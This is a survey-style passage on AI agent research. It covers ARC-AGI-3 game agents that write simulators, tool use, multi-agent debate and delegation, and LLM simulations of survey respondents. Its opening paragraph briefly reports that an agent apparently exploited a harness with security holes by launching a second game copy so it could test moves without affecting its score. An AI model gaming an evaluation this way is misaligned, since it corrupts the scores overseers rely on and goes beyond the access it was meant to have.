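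The agent played each game once. Service failures and usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that it didn't complete with GPT-5.5, so the average may be somewhat low. The evaluation also didn't test a version of the agent without a simulator. Rodionov mentioned preliminary signs that simpler agents might do as well, but those runs used a harness with security holes. In one of them, an agent appears to have started a second copy of the game to try moves without affecting its score, which in effect gave it an exact simulator that it didn't have to write.

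### The July ablation

Rodionov's July 2026 follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, compares four versions of a simplified agent. All four run on Codex with the same access to files, a command line and Python.

- The textual version has to maintain a written description of how the game works. It may write short scripts, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator.
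- The executable version also has to maintain a simulator and a planner as programs, organised however it likes.
- The simplification version adds repeated prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification version adds a fixed structure for the simulator, templates, and programs that replay every attempt and require each predicted frame to match the real one in every cell.

Rodionov ran each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games, for a total of 400 runs across 16 conditions. A later set of 100 runs compared the textual and verification versions using GPT-5.6 Sol and an updated harness. The table gives the average score in percent, with the number of games completed in brackets.

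| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (6) | 33.5 (8) | 30.6 (5) | 39.2 (7) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (7) | 44.7 (9) | 53.1 (11) | 53.7 (12) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (12) | 51.2 (12) | 58.4 (14) | 65.6 (18) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (19) | 69.7 (16) | 73.1 (19) | 74.8 (20) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 (23) | not run | not run | 99.0 (25) |
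| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 (25) | not run | not run | 98.8 (25) |

Requiring a simulator did not help by itself. The executable version scored lower than the textual one in three of the four main settings, and 1.8 points lower on average. Prompts to simplify improved the executable version in three settings but lowered its score in the weakest. The verification version scored highest in every setting, though its lead over the textual version ranged from about 2 to 13 points. Changing the model and its reasoning effort made a larger difference, with the average of the four versions rising from 34 percent in the weakest setting to 73 percent in the strongest.

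Some of these gaps could be luck, because each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.8 percent on a game where the textual version scored 90.6. One failure like that lowers a 25-game average by more than three points. The consistent ranking is better evidence than any single gap. If all four versions were equally good, the verification version would have only about a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in all four main settings.

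But the verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual version in the main study, with Rodionov weighting tokens by their relative price. Raising the textual version's reasoning effort led to higher scores than adding verification, and used fewer weighted tokens, although the study wasn't designed to equalise computation. With GPT-5.5, the textual version at extra-high effort scored 72.5 percent with 68 million weighted tokens, while the verification version at high effort scored 65.6 percent with 205 million. With GPT-5.4, the textual version scored 40.7 percent with 98 million and the verification version 39.2 percent with 148 million. These comparisons don't show whether verification is worthwhile at the highest effort setting, where it still adds a few points and the textual agent can't simply be set to reason more.

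Rodionov answers no to the title's question, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the public games. In that setting, the textual version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41 percent fewer than the human baseline, while the verification version used 7,758.

The textual agent could write a small simulator whenever it needed one and throw it away afterwards. The experiment therefore tests the effect of requiring an agent to maintain a simulator, and doesn't show that simulation was useless. The verification version also differs from the others in several ways, so its advantage could come from the templates or from noticing mistakes in its understanding of the game, as well as from better look-ahead.

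Comparisons among other ARC-AGI-3 agents are even harder to interpret. OPINE-World uses separate components for acting and for writing the simulator, and it also tests candidate programs by exact replay. Arcgentica, from the Agentica team at Symbolica, assigns exploration, modelling, testing and planning to specialised agents. As Rodionov points out, such systems also differ in their models, prompts, memory and test conditions, so we can't tell from their overall scores which part helped.

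### A second ablation

Zeng and colleagues found a larger benefit from writing programs. They ran Schema with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9 percent, while a version that described the game in prose instead of a program scored 58.8. Three other versions kept the program but each lacked one tool. They scored 62.3 percent without replay checks, 59.2 without search, and 52.4 without the automatic stop when a prediction fails.

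Removing the automatic stop reduced performance the most, which suggests that much of a simulator's value comes from exposing mistakes early. On one level of LS20, an agent without the automatic stop wrongly assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after its first failed prediction and ran out of energy.

Look-ahead also helped, even when the agent already understood the rules. On another level of LS20, the version without search had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 recorded transitions, but it worked out its route itself and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65.

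The two ablations may disagree partly by chance, since a single game can move a ten-game average by up to ten points. Opus 4.8 is also a weaker player than GPT-5.6 Sol. Schema's tools need a program to work on, so its prose version probably lost the benefit of those tools as well as the program. Rodionov's prompts for the textual version, by contrast, were written for an agent that keeps notes.

The harness's importance is clearest when the model stays the same. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games at maximum effort.

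| Harness | Maintained simulator | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | No | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's version with better memory | No | 38.3 |
| Codex, as tested by Zeng and colleagues | No | 62.3 |
| Rodionov's textual version | No | 96.0 |
| Schema | Yes | 96.7 |
| Rodionov's verification version | Yes | 98.8 |

The first improvement came only from changes to the model's memory. The official harness had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest observations. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries of the model's history instead of cutting it off, which nearly tripled the score and reduced output tokens to a sixth of the previous number.

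Schema's 34-point lead over Codex is weaker evidence for writing a simulator than it appears, because Rodionov's textual agent closed almost the whole gap without having to maintain one. Its harness prompted it to update its notes between levels, explain each failure, and reconsider its assumptions when it had spent too many actions. The tests used somewhat different conditions, so the remaining difference of a few points between Schema and the textual agent means little. Still, a weak baseline evidently accounts for much of Schema's advantage on these games.

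A program may be more useful in longer games. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, on MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex, using a similar number of tokens. In the Schema run, Astra learned early that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, the program still contained that rule, and a search used it to find a 38-move route through a new room. By then the harness had summarised the conversation at least 20 times, so the program served as a durable memory as well as a simulator.

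On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, the benefit of Schema shrank as the model reasoned more. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with the benchmark's basic harness. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. Schema cost about 15 percent less per completed level, so in this case the simulator seems to have replaced some of the reasoning.

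### Frontier models on ARC Prize's harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on ARC-AGI-3 without giving them a simulator or a place to run code. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

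The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent at high effort in a run that cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The article also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score comes from the Standard harness.

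Scores have since risen further. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with a provider adapter by December. The research group Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that can run offline.

### Why public and semi-private scores differ

Rodionov's 58.12 percent in May and Astra's 62.7 percent in September are not directly comparable because they come from different games. The benchmark has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each: a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for the competition. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those in the public set. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set.

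Developers can also study the public games, even if they never write a rule for a particular one. Rodionov developed the first agent mostly on LS20. To show that a high public score can mean little, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human solutions. It also had researchers design harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize reports that the developer of one winning entry in the competition's first round also found public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

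Rodionov warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. Zeng and colleagues list training cutoffs for both models that fall before the games' release in March 2026, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. None of the near-perfect scores for agents that maintain their own simulators comes from hidden games.

### What the rapid rise implies for explicit world models

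Astra's scores on the hidden games show that a model can master unfamiliar rules without an external simulator, though it may still have used a world model. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a series of changes to the moving parts of a puzzle. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote simulators without game-specific instructions. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

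Strong models thus increasingly do on their own what designers required earlier agents to do. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which suggests that a simulator built from knowledge the agent already has should help less as agents improve. The shrinking gaps in Rodionov's study are weaker support for this than they seem, because scores near 100 leave little room for a difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, verification added 6.6 of the 7.7 points that the textual version had missed.

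ARC-AGI-3 also suits agent-written simulators about as well as a benchmark can. Its games are deterministic, have a clear goal, and run on rules short enough to fit in a program. Replaying past observations would be a weaker check on a simulator of the trip, where chance affects whether flight A lands late.

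## Experiments on tool use and on several model instances working together

An agent can often take an action and read the result instead of predicting it. Tools that allow this give the model information it doesn't have, and they clearly raise scores. Adding more instances of the model has a much less consistent effect. It can help a lot when a task splits into separate parts, but it often hurts when each step depends on the one before. Much of the reported gain from adding instances comes from using more tokens.

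### What tools add to reasoning

The usual loop of thought, action and observation dates from ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022. A model that only wrote a chain of thought couldn't check its facts partway through, and one that only output actions couldn't write out a plan. ReAct prompted the model to alternate between thoughts and actions, so it could use search results to correct its reasoning and then choose a better search.

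Reasoning models are a much stronger baseline than the models of 2022, but tools still help them. Deng and colleagues, who built SR²AM, tested GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting with and without a search engine, a web browser and a Python sandbox (an isolated place to run code). The tools raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 68.4 to 78.3 percent. With the same tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 30-billion-parameter SR²AM both scored higher than GPT-5.4 did without them.

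GPT-5.4 reasoned at length in both conditions, so extra thinking is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the test didn't equalise computation. The average alone doesn't show that tools help much with mathematics or science. Three of the benchmarks involve finding information on the web, and a gain of 36 points on each of those, with none on the other eight, would produce the same overall rise.

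Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, propose a measure of how much a task depends on interaction. If R<sub>i</sub> is the best achievable score with interaction and R<sub>s</sub> is the best score from a single pass without it, the measure is

(R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>s</sub>) / R<sub>i</sub>.

They call a task agentic if the result exceeds some threshold. GPT-5.4's two averages give 9.9/78.3, or about 13 percent. This estimate is rough because neither score is the best possible and GPT-5.4 wrote a long chain of thought even without tools.

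A tool result, unlike an imagined one, comes from something other than the model. Suppose a model writes a program to choose the cheapest trip and predicts that it will pick flight B. The timetable lists the midnight train as 00:00, which the program wrongly treats as the start of the day, so it calculates that both flights miss the train and adds a taxi fare to each. If the model overlooked this error when writing the code, it will probably overlook it again when predicting the output. Running the program reveals the mistake because it picks flight A instead of B.

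In principle, the model could have found that error by tracing its code line by line, so here the computer mainly supplies reliable computation. But running code can also reveal facts the model could not work out by reasoning alone, such as the contents of a file it has never seen. A test, however, checks only what its author thought of.

### Voting, debate and delegation

Several instances can plan the trip by voting, debating or delegating. In a vote, each instance works alone and a program takes the most common answer, as in the self-consistency baseline that nearly matched RAP on grade-school mathematics. In a debate, the instances read each other's answers and revise their own for a set number of rounds. In delegation, a lead agent divides the task among the others and combines their reports.

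If each of five instances independently picks the right flight with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32, which is worse than using a single instance. (With more than two possible answers, voting can still help when each instance is right less than half the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered.) Real gains tend to be smaller because instances of one model often make the same mistakes. If all five wrongly answer that the last train leaves at one in the morning, voting can't correct the error.

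Debate is meant to correct errors by having several instances of a model question each other. In 2023 Du and colleagues, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, reported that several instances gave more accurate answers after a debate than one instance did alone. But the number of answers matters as well as the discussion. Three instances that each answer once and revise twice generate nine answers, and they also have to read each other's work, so a vote using the same amount of compute could include at least nine independent answers.

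*Debate or Vote* (2025) isolates the effect of discussion by comparing a majority vote on the instances' first answers with the result after several rounds of debate. However, the debate still uses more computation than the vote. According to Kim, Gu and colleagues, Smit and colleagues found that debate does not reliably outperform methods such as self-consistency, and that its benefits depend heavily on the task and the settings.

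Many debates also end in a vote, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared rules for ending a debate. Voting did 13.2 percent better on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8 percent better on knowledge tasks. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which weighting each vote by the instance's confidence worked slightly better than an unweighted vote, provided the confidence estimates were first calibrated.

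### One agent with the same token budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and required combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

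The single agent could use the whole budget in one call. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final call wrote the answer. In another design, the instances had different roles, such as fact extractor and skeptic. In the debate, two instances answered the question and then criticised each other's answers. In the ensemble, the instances answered independently, as in a simple vote, but a judge picked the best answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two benchmarks. It omits a fifth multi-agent design, which solved subtasks in parallel.

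| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The multi-agent designs led at 100 tokens, but the models barely reasoned at that length, so the lead means little. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average, though at 10,000 tokens it was less than a point ahead of the role, debate and ensemble designs. A large token budget therefore removes most of the disadvantage of splitting the work among agents, but doesn't make splitting it better than using a single agent.

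The comparison may even understate the single agent's efficiency, because it often used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent wrote about 260 tokens of visible thinking per question and answered 33.1 percent of the questions correctly. In the sequential design, it wrote about 530 tokens per question and answered 28.7 percent correctly.

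Debate did better in some settings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single agent 41.9 percent. But instructing the single agent in the prompt to identify ambiguities and weigh possible interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5 percent, which closed most of the gap.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. A result called the data processing inequality says that

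I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C provides about Y. Passing on a message can lose information but can't add any. If one instance reads the fare rules and reports only that flight A is €60 cheaper, the instance that makes the booking won't learn that A is non-refundable.

The inequality guarantees an advantage only for an agent that uses its whole context perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested imperfect use by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70 percent the sequential design did clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences, which more closely resembles reading a long and cluttered document, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

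The guarantee also requires that the messages contain nothing from outside C. None of the systems in this study had tools. An instance that searches the web can report facts that were never in the lead agent's context, so the argument doesn't rule out a gain from having several instances run separate searches.

Choosing between the answers of two systems may also improve accuracy. Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the sequential system both answered 265 correctly, only the single agent got another 124 right, and only the sequential system got another 72 right. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39.2 percent, about six points more than the single agent. A second attempt can therefore help, but only if there is a way to identify the better answer, such as a test or a reliable source.

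### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested agents with tools, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. The prompts and tools were the same for every design. The five designs were a single agent, independent instances, a lead agent with subagents, a group of equals that debated, and a hybrid in which a lead agent controlled subagents that also talked to each other. A revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The table gives average success rates in percent for three of the designs.

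| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent instances | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
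| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Relative to the single agent, the lead-agent design performed 80.8 percent better on financial analysis and 50.3 percent worse on PlanCraft. Debate and the hybrid also gained more than 70 percent on finance and lost about 40 percent on PlanCraft. The average relative change across all benchmarks and multi-agent designs was −0.3 percent, so a developer who added agents without considering the task would gain nothing on average.

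The researchers illustrate the contrast with two examples. To analyse a merger, three subagents can work at the same time: one reads the news, another searches the company's regulatory filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent did the same searches one after another and examined less material. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three short steps: looking up the recipe, putting the diorite in the crafting grid, and crafting the wall. A multi-agent system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although any one of them could have done the whole task with less discussion.

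In the design with independent instances, a final step joined the outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so nothing could remove a mistake. The design's poor results therefore aren't evidence against voting.

It is also unclear whether the token budgets were equal. The study describes them as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But it also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the lead-agent design, on a scale it doesn't explain. The two designs' success rates are almost identical, at 46.6 and 46.3 percent, so their successes per token would also be nearly equal if they had used the same number of tokens. If the multi-agent systems used more, the extra computation may explain part of their gain on financial analysis, and their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking because they occurred despite it.

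The researchers propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the evidence for the effect of task structure. The threshold depends on a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The single agent also scored below the threshold on Terminal-Bench, yet the lead-agent design did worse there. However, each design attempted only 20 tasks per model on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so small differences on those two benchmarks are weak evidence.

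Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. The single agent took about 7 turns per task, the lead-agent design about 28 and the hybrid 44. A curve fitted to the averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the total really stayed at 4,800 tokens, six agents would have about 70 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. A larger budget or fewer messages would relax this limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise reports that efficiency doesn't scale in proportion to the number of agents, and that structured coordination keeps the overhead down.

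### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product for tasks that divide easily into parts. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at once, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent can order more searches before it writes the report, and a separate agent adds the citations.

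With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 percent. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

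The system is expensive to run because it uses so many tokens. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". On BrowseComp, it found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Although this is a correlation, it is a good reason not to credit the whole 90.2 percent gain to the division of labour.

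However, a single agent might not use four times as many tokens well, because its searches would all fill one context, while each subagent starts with an empty one and returns only what matters. Tran and Kiela's short questions hardly tested this advantage. Anthropic also reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions, which may justify the extra tokens even if the answers are no better.

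Delegation also caused errors. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced such problems, but Anthropic still considered most coding a poor fit because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately. The slight losses on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with that judgement. Both accounts are based on models from 2025, and newer models may coordinate better.

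### Several perspectives in one chain of thought

Reasoning models may already do internally some of what debate provides. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined how DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and several models without reasoning training answered 8,262 problems. They used a language model to detect signs of conversation in each chain of thought, such as a question followed by an answer or a conflict between two views. These signs were much more common in the reasoning models, even after controlling for length. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to pose a question and then answer it.

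To test whether these habits improve reasoning, the researchers changed a small model's internal activity while it played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers had identified a pattern of activity associated with surprise in conversation, which appears on words such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns helped much less.

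The intervention clearly affects reasoning, but it is debatable whether the model is simulating a conversation. The researchers count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, although it could equally be one reasoner noticing a mistake. The intervention also made the model check its result against the target about six more times per problem, which is an obvious way to do better at Countdown. In their statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain, but the analysis relies on a language model's counts of those strategies.

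A training experiment provides separate evidence. The researchers trained small models on solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the required format. After 40 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 38 percent if it had started with dialogues and 28 percent if it had started with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. But a Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. It also began to question and contradict itself more often, although the training did not directly reward this.

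This makes separate instances seem less necessary for reasoning about material that one model can read in full. A single chain of thought can propose an answer, object to it and revise it without losing information in messages between instances, which may help explain why Tran and Kiela's single agent did so well. But Kim, Lai and colleagues didn't compare such a chain of thought with an actual group of instances. The perspectives in one chain also aren't independent, because each follows from what the model has already written, so an early mistake can affect all the later ones. Because they share one context and are produced one at a time, they can't replace subagents that search different sources simultaneously.

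## Studies that simulate groups of people to predict outcomes

Several instances of a model can each play a different person instead of cooperating on a task. Researchers then use the group's answers, or what happens when its members interact, to predict what real people will do. In these studies, "agent-based" and "simulation" describe the same activity. Simulated groups have predicted survey answers and experimental results fairly well. It is doubtful that the simulation explains this accuracy, though, because a model often predicts the outcome at least as well when a researcher asks for it directly.

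### From written rules to personas

In a classical agent-based model, such as the airline's simulation of a higher fare for flight A, a programmer writes the rule each traveller uses to choose a flight. For example, travellers might take the cheapest flight that lands before the last train. Anyone can read the rule, but it leaves out a traveller's dread of arriving late unless the programmer thought to include it.

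A language model can replace the rule that decides each simulated person's choice. The researcher writes a persona, or description of one person (say, a 34-year-old nurse who once spent a night in an airport), and the model chooses a flight as that person. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues call this generative agent-based modelling. The predicted share for each flight is the number of simulated people who choose it divided by the size of the group. Alternatively, the model can give a probability for every option as each persona, and the researcher averages these across the group. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tries both methods.

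Realistic personas are hard to obtain. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that sources such as the US census mostly give the distribution of each trait separately. They might show how many people are nurses and how many people are 34, but not how many 34-year-old nurses have a low income and dislike flying.

Much of this work follows the design of Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which 25 characters lived in a small simulated town. Each character had a memory, a running plain-text record of what it had seen and done. Before a character acted, the system retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. The language model also periodically wrote reflections, which are broader conclusions drawn from those entries, and planned each character's day. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers gave one character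 the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Other characters spread the invitation, and some turned up. The researchers were testing whether the behaviour was believable, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how many guests a real party would attract.

Interaction between agents is the best reason to expect a simulated group to capture something that a single answer would miss. Travellers might warn each other about a flight, for instance, and the effect of thousands of such warnings is hard to work out in one chain of thought. But simulating interaction takes a lot of computation. A run of *SocioVerse2* (2026) with 19,235 agents and 15 steps takes about 275,000 model calls, even though the system handles similar agents in batches. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) also warns that behaviour may become more uniform over long runs. In the main studies that check their predictions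 against real people, each simulated person answers without interacting with the others.

### A thousand interviewed people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed test of individual simulations in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered everything again, which showed how consistent each person's answers were over time.

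To simulate a participant, the researchers put information about the participant in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They withheld the answer to each question they tested and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the percentage of GSS answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
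| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on other participants' interviews and answers | 75.2 |
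| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent, which *Position* (2025) lists among the field's most compelling results. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency with themselves. The best prompted simulation now reaches 92 percent by the same measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent. The measure therefore makes a modest gain look like near-perfect imitation.

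Predictions based on a person's age, race and politics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview helped a good deal, and most of that benefit remained when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of the transcript, which left accuracy at 67.1 percent. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work without imagining the student's life. Conventional decision trees did as well as the best prompted simulation, although they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

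In the economic games, none of this information helped. The average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28) and worse than the participants' own consistency (0.21). The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that earned the most money.

Simulating a person to get a single survey answer differs little from asking the model to predict that answer directly, because the model gets the same transcript and question either way. The comparisons in the table vary the information the model gets about the person. They show that including an interview helps, but they don't isolate any benefit from simulating the person.

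### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulation and direct prediction are easier to tell apart when the outcome concerns a whole group. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, circulated in 2024 and has since appeared in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative US samples, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the message the respondent would read and the question that followed. If the simulated answers average 5.6 with the message and 5.0 without it, the predicted effect is 0.6.

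The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Position* says that the predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in effects after adjustment for measurement error. That figure is probably the adjusted correlation, 0.91, which would make the share of variation about 83 percent. On a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

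GPT-4 also overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. A high correlation can hide this, since predictions that were all exactly twice the true effect would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between two messages than to deciding whether either is worth its cost. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the overestimate was much larger, with a median factor of 8.2 for personas made from demographic facts and 4.9 for those based on interviews and surveys.

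Other studies found similar results. *Can AI agents simulate A/B test outcomes* compared simulated customers with 67 past marketing tests. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 70 percent of the time and again exaggerated its size. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to predict which groups a policy will help.

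Training on human data improves the predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model's answers matched the human distribution 36 percent better on experiments left out of the training, though *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) puts the improvement over the original model at 26 percent. The gain comes from new evidence about people, which would presumably also help a model that predicts the outcome directly.

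### Why simulated people are too alike

If a hundred similar travellers each have a 60 percent chance of choosing flight B, about sixty real travellers would choose it. A model that picks the most likely option for each persona predicts that all hundred would choose it, even though it correctly identified each traveller's most likely choice.

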